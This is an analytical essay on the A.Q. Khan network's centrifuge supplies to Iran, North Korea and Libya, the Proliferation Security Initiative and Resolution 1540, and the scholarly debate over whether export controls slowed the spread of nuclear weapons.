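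According to Albright and Hinderstein, the network sent Iran 500 older centrifuges in the mid-1990s, some of them retired from Pakistan's own programme. Pakistan's government says the transfers ended in 1991. The Institute for Science and International Security (2008), citing the IAEA, reported that Iran also received drawings of the faster model in 1995 but did not start work on it until 2002 because it lacked staff.

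Five hundred of the older machines could have produced only about a quarter of the weapons-grade uranium needed for a bomb each year. The designs and working examples mattered more, because Iranian engineers could build on them. They have since developed at least ten centrifuge models, according to *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from RUSI, the London defence institute. Iran also ran its own covert purchasing abroad, so its programme survived the end of Khan's network in 2004.

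Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* reported that Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran had declared a fourth, at Isfahan, on 12 June, and inspectors were due there the day the bombing began. They have still not seen it and do not know exactly where it is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

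The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire followed on 8 April, and in June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to agree on the nuclear programme and sanctions, but they missed the deadline. In early December Iran's foreign minister said that diplomacy was still possible but that Iran did not trust the United States, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026).

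Iran has not accounted for its uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Grossi told the agency's board in November that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power plant (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). The agency also cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has, because in February 2021 its inspectors lost access to the workshops that make them.

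### North Korea

Much less is known about the network's dealings with North Korea. RUSI estimates that the network delivered around two dozen centrifuges and some measuring equipment in about 2000. Albright and Hinderstein report that it also provided designs and lists of potential suppliers. Laufer reports suspicions that the transfers ran from about 1997 to 2003, while Pakistan's government says they stopped in 2001.

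Many analysts suspect that Pakistan bartered nuclear technology for North Korean missiles. Pakistan had worked with North Korea on missiles since 1992, and it was short of foreign currency in 1996. In 2001 American satellites detected missile components being loaded onto a Pakistani cargo plane outside Pyongyang. Intelligence officials assumed that the components were payment for nuclear technology, but they had no hard evidence.

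North Korea's government at first denied having any centrifuges. In 2010 it showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a modern plant with about 2,000 of them, which appeared to be running. The two dozen centrifuges Khan supplied could have served as models, but North Korea had to make the rest or buy the parts elsewhere. Like Iran, it relied heavily on its own covert purchasing.

### Libya and the BBC China

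Libya bought far more than the other two but never enriched any uranium with its purchases. Arab News reported that Libyan officials first met Khan in 1984 and renewed contact in 1995. According to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, they initially told inspectors only about the 1995 contact and corrected their account after members of the network gave the IAEA a different one.

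In 1997 the Khan network supplied Libya with 20 complete centrifuges and parts for 200 more. In 2000 Libya received two centrifuges of a faster type and ordered 10,000, enough to make uranium for about ten weapons a year. Around the end of 2001 the network also supplied documents on weapon design. The IAEA concluded in May 2004 that the network had been "of decisive importance" to Libya's weapons programme. The CIA thought that Khan had charged 100 million dollars, but the Libyans told American officials that they had thought the price was 200 million. Some of the goods were so poor that Khan had to replace them, and much of the equipment barely left its packing crates.

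By 2003 American and British intelligence had informants inside the network. That October they learned that the *BBC China*, a German-owned cargo ship on its way from Dubai to Tripoli, was carrying centrifuge parts. The German government had the owner divert it to Taranto in southern Italy. On 4 October officials there gave the captain the numbers of five containers to unload. The containers held thousands of components from the Malaysian factory.

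The interdiction missed at least one other container of Turkish-made parts, which stayed on the ship and reached Libya in March 2004. Libya had by then renounced its programme and reported the delivery itself. If it had still wanted the bomb, its engineers would have received those parts despite one of the most successful interdictions on record.

The seizure also gave the United States and Britain physical evidence they could use in talks with Libya without exposing their informants. In December 2003 Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, renounced nuclear weapons. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, said the seizure had played a "major, perhaps dispositive role". RUSI judged more modestly that it left Qaddafi less room for manoeuvre in the negotiations, which is easier to support. The timing fits both views, and Qaddafi may also have had other reasons for his decision.

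In early 2004 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, warned Musharraf that the United States would go public about Khan within weeks. Pakistani authorities detained Khan, and on 4 February he confessed on television, in English, to an "error of judgment". Musharraf pardoned him soon afterwards and kept him under house arrest.

Prosecutors had little success with Khan's associates. Albright and Hinderstein reported in early 2005 that Pakistan had detained many people but prosecuted none. Malaysia was holding Tahir but had not announced any charges. Police elsewhere had arrested several suppliers, including Johan Meyer of Tradefin, who admitted knowing that his equipment was for an enrichment plant. Investigations were under way in at least ten countries, but many had started slowly, and some prosecutors did not know what their counterparts abroad had learned about their own citizens. Early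 publicity about the *BBC China* may also have prompted some members of the network to destroy evidence.

Fitzpatrick found that by 2007 none of the 40 publicly named associates was still in the trade, although some might have been lying low. The network's knowledge is harder to eliminate. Asharq Al-Awsat reported the IAEA's 2008 finding that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, was in electronic form, so nobody can be sure how many copies exist.

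### The Proliferation Security Initiative

In December 2002 a Spanish warship stopped the *So San*, a North Korean freighter bound for Yemen, and found 15 Scud missiles under bags of cement. The sale was legal, so Spain had to let the ship go. Partly in response, President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in Kraków on 31 May 2003. The United States and ten other governments published its principles that September.

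States that endorse the principles say they will try to stop shipments related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them, share information about suspicious cargoes, and strengthen their own laws. The promise is political, not legally binding, and the PSI has no headquarters or budget. Dunne (2013), in *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, stresses that it also creates no new legal powers. Dunne, who used to run counter-proliferation policy at the British customs authority, points out that the PSI alone would not have given Spain grounds to seize the *So San*'s cargo.

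In international waters, a navy usually needs permission from the state where a ship is registered before it can board. To speed up these requests, the United States had signed ship-boarding agreements with 11 states by 2013, including Panama and Liberia, which have the largest registers of foreign ships. The agreements don't give consent in advance or any right to seize cargo, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Proliferation Security Initiative*. Customs officers carry out most interdictions in port, where national law applies and containers are easier to open.

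By June 2026, 116 states had endorsed the Proliferation Security Initiative's principles, according to the National Defense University's *NDU Facilitates Counterproliferation Tabletop Exercise During Nordic-Baltic PSI Engagement in Norway* (2026). The initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024) includes Malaysia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, where Khan's associates had worked. Pakistan, South Africa, China, India and Russia are not on the list, although Dunne counted Russia as a participant in 2013.

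### Counting the successes

Bush administration officials repeatedly presented the *BBC China* seizure as a PSI success. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, said in February 2004 that the initiative had "already proven its worth" by stopping the shipment. But Boese (2005), in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*, quotes John Wolf, then assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, who called the operation "separate" from the PSI and said it came out of earlier efforts to track Khan. A foreign official familiar with the seizure agreed.

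On 27 May 2005 Rice, by then secretary of state, still called the seizure a success of the PSI. Four days later she said only that the PSI had provided a "framework for action". Stephen Rademaker, another State Department official, argued that nobody could say whether an interdiction involving several PSI countries was a PSI interdiction, which would mean his colleagues had no basis for crediting this seizure to the PSI.

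Wolf's account is more convincing. The intelligence work had begun years before, and the ship was diverted with its owner's cooperation to a port where Italian law applied. In April 2003, a month before Bush announced the PSI, German authorities had already intercepted a ship carrying tubing to North Korea that was apparently meant for centrifuges. The PSI may have made the four governments more willing to cooperate in October, but there is no public evidence that the seizure depended on it.

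In July 2006 Robert Joseph, an undersecretary of state, said that the PSI had "played a key role in helping to interdict more than 30 shipments". According to Arms Control Today's *Interdiction Initiative Results Obscure*, he singled out only one example, the *BBC China*. Two years later the US government described five other cases, which Boese (2008) examined in *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed*. Only one of the five took place before Joseph spoke, so at most one could have been among the shipments he counted.

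In that case, in February 2005, American officials warned a European government that a firm was about to send Iran coolers suitable for a heavy-water reactor, and the government refused an export licence under its existing law. The other four, in 2006 and 2007, involved missile-related goods or flights, including a Syrian plane bound for North Korea that another country barred from its airspace. Boese noted that four of the five transactions already conflicted with national law or UN resolutions, so nobody can know whether governments would have stopped them without the PSI.

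Defenders reply that publishing more would expose informants and methods, and might strain relations with governments that helped quietly. This is a serious argument, because early publicity may have damaged the Khan investigations. Participants also keep some operations secret even from one another, so no government has a full count. Secrecy explains why evidence for the 30 interdictions is missing, but it doesn't show that they happened.

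American officials have also said that the PSI should be judged by how much better prepared governments are to act, not by the number of seizures, and Dunne takes a similar view. By 2008 participants had held 35 exercises involving more than 70 countries. Customs officials who already know their foreign counterparts can probably act faster when a ship is due in port within days, but exercises are weak evidence of what governments will do when a shipment matters to them.

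### Resolution 1540

The PSI is voluntary, and the NSG's rules apply only to its members. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to make it a crime to help non-state actors acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to maintain effective export controls. The United States had proposed such a resolution in September 2003, before the *BBC China* seizure. It also wanted the resolution to endorse interdiction, but China and Russia prevented that, according to *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, a chapter in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation in International Law*.

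Effective export controls were now an international obligation for countries like Malaysia. But many developing countries lacked the lawyers, customs officers and technical experts to run them, and some governments objected that the Security Council was imposing rules that states should have negotiated in a treaty. Three years later, Fitzpatrick found that many countries still had no laws on nuclear-related trade, that more had yet to put controls into practice, and that few backed them with thorough investigations and strict penalties.

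In May 2004, NSG members agreed that every member's law should include the power to block suspicious exports of unlisted items, a power that some governments, including the American one, already had. This closed a gap that Khan's buyers had used in several member states. But officials can use the power only if they suspect the buyer, and Khan's associates had taken great care to look like ordinary customers.

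## How far did supply controls slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

Despite export controls, Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons and Iran learned to enrich uranium. Controls can't stop every determined buyer, but they might still have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons in any of three ways. Fewer governments may have tried to get the bomb, because they doubted they could buy what they needed. Fewer of those that tried may have succeeded. And those that succeeded may have taken longer or paid more.

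Each effect would leave different evidence. If controls discouraged governments from trying, internal papers should show leaders dropping the idea because nobody would sell to them, rather than because an ally had promised to protect them. If controls made attempts fail, states that lost their suppliers should have failed more often than similar states that kept theirs. Delay should be the easiest to see, because a programme's own records would show which orders fell through and how long its engineers spent on substitutes, but few governments have opened such records.

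### Competition among sellers

The fullest case that controls worked is Gheorghe's (2019) *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, which argues that competition among sellers spreads nuclear weapons. Sellers who fear losing a contract cut their prices, which leaves the buyer more money for a weapons programme. They offer better products, such as a larger reactor that also yields more plutonium. Most importantly, they relax their conditions, because a supplier that requires strict safeguards loses business to one that accepts weaker ones.

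India benefited from competition between supplier countries in the 1950s. Its officials let the British know that other governments were interested, and in 1955 Britain handed over the designs for India's first research reactor on better terms than France had offered in 1951. That July Homi Bhabha, who ran India's nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow just as the Americans were arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials then left the Americans unsure what the Soviet Union had offered. American firms later built India's first nuclear power stations.

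Gheorghe illustrates the buyer's advantage with the number of ways to choose *r* suppliers from *n*, which is *n*!/(*r*!(*n* − *r*)!). A buyer who pits four suppliers against each other at a time has 210 possible combinations if there are ten suppliers, 35 if there are seven (the size of the original London group), 5 if there are five, and 1 if there are four. These figures exaggerate what the buyer loses as suppliers drop out, since ten suppliers can make only ten rival offers in any one round. Suppliers can also limit the buyer's options without anyone leaving the market. If all ten insist on the same safeguards, the buyer can't get looser ones by switching.

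In this theory, only great powers can hold sellers to common terms, and rivalry among the great powers makes that harder. Gheorghe therefore expects many new nuclear-armed states in the early Cold War, fewer once the United States and the Soviet Union began to cooperate in the mid-1970s, and very few after 1991, when the United States had no equal. To test this, she identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. She counts seven new nuclear-armed states in 1945–74, two in 1975–90 and one, North Korea, in 1991–2014. South Africa also gave up its weapons in that last period.

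The periods differ in length, so rates are more useful than totals. The number of new nuclear-armed states fell from about 2.3 a decade to 1.3 and then 0.4, as Gheorghe predicts. But ten countries is a very small sample, and the first drop depends on how one counts. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all tested a bomb by the end of 1952, when the nuclear market was only beginning. Excluding them and starting in 1953 lowers the early rate to 1.8 a decade. Gheorghe counts India as nuclear-armed from its 1974 test, but some scholars don't. If India is also moved to the second period, three countries got the bomb in the 22 years before the suppliers organised and three in the 16 years after, so the pace rose. The drop after 1990 does not depend on these choices.

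Gheorghe's trade figures also cover only whole facilities, not component parts. They show that governments nearly stopped selling enrichment and reprocessing plants after 1975, and that the few later sales came with strict safeguards. That was a real change, but Pakistan, Iran and Libya got their centrifuges largely through the trade in parts. Gheorghe treats Iran and North Korea as exceptions that support her theory, because both had to turn to Pakistan, which was outside the NSG. This is only partly right, because some of Khan's workshops were in Turkey and South Africa, which were NSG members.

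South Korea is better evidence for her. In 1969 President Nixon told American allies to do more for their own defence, and President Park Chung-hee responded by seeking at least the option of a bomb. His government approached Canada for heavy-water reactors and France for a reprocessing plant. American intelligence analysts thought South Korea could have a weapon within ten years. American officials then got France to agree to withdraw its offer in return for compensation, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea gave up the French plant. The United States also threatened to stop funding the reactors it had already sold and to end all nuclear trade. In January 1976 South Korea began to back down, and it never obtained the plant.

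South Korea's attempt failed because it lost access to the supplies it needed. This happened mainly because of direct American pressure on three governments, including South Korea's, which depended on the United States for its defence. The NSG's rules probably mattered less, since they exempted contracts already signed and had barely come into use. The London talks may still have helped by assuring the French and Canadians that competitors would not take over the sale.

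Gheorghe's third case, Romania, is less convincing. In 1978, after the NSG had published its guidelines, a French firm sold Romania shielded rooms for handling used reactor fuel, and Romanian scientists extracted plutonium in them in 1985. Romania gave up its nuclear weapons ambitions only after the fall of its communist dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, in December 1989. Gheorghe argues, probably correctly, that by then it could not have bought the rest of what it needed, but the new government may not have wanted a bomb at all. Her theory assumes that a state wants a bomb and explains only how it gets one, so it can't settle whether supply controls or the change of government mattered more.

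### The argument that the barrier has already gone

Kemp (2014) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former State Department adviser, argues that almost any state can now make basic gas centrifuges, a 1960s technology, without foreign help or controlled imports. He bases this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies. He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, as he explained in MIT News' *3 Questions*.

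Reports of his figures differ slightly. The abstract mentions twenty countries, but in the interview Kemp spoke of 21 programmes. Nextgov's *Expert: Curbing Tech Transfers Isn't Stopping Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts 13 that built enrichment facilities without outside help. These may be different measures, since a country could manage with few resources and still have had some help. Either figure is about two thirds of the countries Kemp studied.

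Enriching uranium for weapons takes a much smaller plant now than it did during the Second World War. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp, who says that the wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed about 12,000 people and covered 44 acres. He estimates that a centrifuge plant able to enrich uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria, need a few dozen technicians and cost as little as $20 million in 2014. Such a plant is also easy to hide. If Kemp is right, a government that can't buy export-controlled goods can do without them.

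By Jenkins's account, Kemp accepts that controls force states to develop centrifuges at home and spend time fixing the problems that follow. According to Nextgov, he also thinks controls help to restrict more advanced centrifuges and other routes to the bomb, which would include plutonium. So he accepts that controls can slow a centrifuge programme, though he disputes that they can prevent one.

Some of the countries Kemp studied, such as Italy and Sweden, were industrial, and what Swedish engineers could do is weak evidence of what Libyan engineers could do. Around 1960 the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated that non-industrial countries such as Cuba or Egypt would need about eight years to build centrifuges. It also thought they would need help from a more advanced country and would struggle to keep the plant completely secret, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic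 Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*. Manufacturing skills have spread widely since 1960, which supports Kemp's argument. But he made the claim more loosely in 2012, when *Zippe's Centrifuges* quoted him as writing that at least twenty countries had "built or acquired" the technology. A state that acquired centrifuges from abroad has not shown that it could build them.

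Kemp's argument faces a more serious difficulty. Pakistan, Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea all sought centrifuges for weapons, or probably did, and all five went abroad for designs, parts or advice. Iraq first tried something close to what Kemp describes. According to ExportControls.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, its centrifuge programme began in 1987 with an old design that an American professor had published openly. By early 1988 the Iraqis were having trouble making the parts and running test machines, and they turned to a German firm, H+H.

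If foreign supply saves a programme years, losing it delays the programme by years. This is true even if, as Kemp could answer, these governments bought abroad because it was quicker and would have managed alone in the end. *Frustration and Delay* (2019), by the political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch, argues that slowing a programme is an important secondary effect of supply controls, even when they don't end it. Delay matters most if the government may change its mind. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, before it had built its enrichment plant, and with a few more years of easy buying it might have got much further.

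### What the statistics show

Other researchers have asked whether countries that receive nuclear help are more likely to get the bomb. Matthew Kroenig found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received sensitive assistance, meaning help with the technologies closest to a weapon, such as enrichment and reprocessing. Matthew Fuhrmann studied a wider range of help, using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries with more agreements were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them. Both researchers compared countries year by year and tried to allow for other influences, such as military threats.

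If foreign assistance helps governments get the bomb, refusing it should make them less likely to succeed. But a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to look for help, and this may explain some of the correlation between receiving assistance and getting the bomb. Researchers can adjust for this statistically only as far as they can measure what governments secretly want. Alexander Montgomery has also argued that foreign assistance sometimes impedes a nuclear programme.

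Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, tested a related belief, that nuclear power leads to nuclear weapons. He used data on each country for each year from 1954 to 2000 and found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to begin seeking weapons. Among countries that did seek them, those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to acquire them.

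In his raw counts, which run to 2009, 28 countries had nuclear energy programmes and never pursued weapons. Of the 17 countries that pursued weapons after 1954, only Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan had an energy programme first, and only Argentina already had a power reactor running. So 5 of the 33 countries that began with civilian nuclear energy, or about 15 per cent, went on to seek weapons. With so few cases, a significance test could easily miss a moderate effect.

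Miller's result is compatible with Kroenig's, because power reactors and enrichment plants are different technologies. Together they suggest that controls work best when they focus on enrichment and reprocessing, and that denying countries ordinary reactors achieves less. American diplomacy in the 1970s also supports this conclusion. Miller finds that the United States wholly or partly succeeded in blocking exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or in tightening the safeguards on them. Of the five, only Pakistan built a bomb, and it did so by enriching uranium instead of separating plutonium.

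He also explains that civilian trade might deter a country from seeking nuclear weapons, because a country with power reactors usually imports fuel and equipment and would lose them if it faced sanctions over a weapons programme. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those 12 belonged to the NSG. The suppliers' rules may therefore matter less as a barrier than as a threat to cut off trade a country already relies on.

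### Five programmes compared

The table compares five countries that sought nuclear weapons or whose centrifuge work raised strong suspicions that they did. The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement. Libya, for example, had wanted a bomb long before it renewed contact with Khan in 1995.

| Country | Time from start to result | Foreign supply | Delay due to controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Three years to working centrifuges (1975–78); a weapon by 1990 | Urenco designs and European parts | Lost the French reprocessing plant; no clear delay in enrichment |
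| Iraq | Centrifuge work from 1987; no weapon when war halted it in 1991 | Dual-use imports and German advice | Unknown |
| Iran | About 19 years to its announcement of enriched uranium (1987–2006); no weapon | Khan's designs and parts, then its own covert buying | Probably some, but staff shortages also slowed the work |
| Libya | No enriched uranium after eight years (1995–2003) | Nearly everything, mostly from Khan | Small until the *BBC China* seizure in 2003 |
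| North Korea | Reactor begun in 1980; first test in 2006. Khan's centrifuges in about 2000; a large plant by 2010 | Khan's sample machines, then its own covert buying | None clear for plutonium; unknown for enrichment |

In these histories, the later buyers of centrifuges were generally slower than Pakistan, as one would expect if export controls had tightened. Pakistan did most of its early buying before governments controlled the parts it wanted, whereas Iran was still building up its programme when the NSG adopted dual-use controls in 1992. But Pakistan also had Khan himself, while Iran was short of staff. None of the histories gives a confident estimate of how many years of delay the controls caused.

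Another limit of supply controls is that refusing to sell a country a plant does not help if it builds its own, as North Korea did for its plutonium programme. It built its reactor in secret. Miller reports that American intelligence detected the construction in 1982 but did not realise until 1984 that the reactor was well suited to making plutonium. By 1992, IAEA analysts thought North Korea had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

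Some scholars think Iraq and Libya failed because their programmes were badly run. Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), blames political leaders who interfere with their scientists. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016) traces the failures in both countries to weak state institutions. Even Kemp, who thinks the technology is easy, says a state must know how to run a research programme, and names Libya and "possibly Iraq" as countries that didn't know how.

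Libya fits this explanation well. It unpacked little of what Khan sold it, so more supplies would not have solved its problem. Iraq fits less well because, although bad management may have delayed its programme by years, the programme was still advancing. Miller judges that Iraq was probably only a few years from a rudimentary nuclear capability when the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme. Iraq had made that progress with imported goods, and other governments had hardly noticed.

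The effects of poor management and export controls can also compound each other. A well-run laboratory that can't buy a part may learn to make it, while a badly run one may wait for a smuggler and then receive a faulty one. Kemp, too, accepts that technology barriers can aggravate a state's internal weaknesses. If so, controls work best against the least capable buyers.

### Other reasons for the decline

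Several other things changed as the suppliers tightened their rules. Most countries joined the NPT in the two decades after 1970. The United States put pressure on allies such as South Korea and Taiwan. In 1978 it made full-scope safeguards a condition of its own nuclear exports, fourteen years before the NSG did. Miller's earlier *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) dates the success of economic and political sanctions from the late 1970s.

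The NSG's 1992 reforms came within about two years of other events that could also have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons: the Cold War ended, South Africa dismantled its weapons and France joined the NPT. Only ten states have built nuclear weapons, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the reforms, so no statistical method can reliably separate their effect from that of the other events.

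Interest in the bomb was falling too. Gheorghe counts twelve countries between 1975 and 1980 that wanted a bomb, wanted the means to build one quickly or already had those means. By 2014, she finds, only Saudi Arabia was still trying to reach that position. She thinks many of the twelve would have succeeded if the NSG had not existed. That may be true of a few, but we can't tell from the count whether the others stopped because they lost their suppliers or because they no longer wanted a bomb or the means to build one.

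Kemp's own evidence makes falling demand hard to dismiss as an explanation. Most of the countries that learned to make centrifuges never built a weapon, and export controls can't explain restraint in a country that no longer needs the imports. In the MIT News interview, Kemp attributes this restraint mainly to good relations with the United States and the absence of a serious threat. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, gives more credit to the NPT, because its members would rather keep the treaty than start an arms race with their neighbours. *The Right Tool* (2021), a comparison of policies against proliferation, found that offers of lasting cooperation were most likely to succeed, while some of the best-known coercive policies were most likely to backfire.

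The evidence is also biased in the other direction. Miller argues that sanctions look less effective than they are because they work best on governments that never start a programme, and those governments don't appear in the record of sanctions imposed. The same must be true of export controls. Historians can count the bombs that Pakistan and North Korea built, but they will rarely find evidence that a government decided against a programme because of the likely difficulty or expense.

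Supply and demand are also hard to separate. A government that expects a programme to take fifteen years, and expects to lose its reactor fuel along the way, may decide that it doesn't want a bomb. A researcher would probably record that as falling demand, although export controls had helped to cause it. South Korea's retreat in 1976 could be attributed to either supply or demand, because American officials cut it off from its suppliers and threatened its civilian nuclear industry in the same months.
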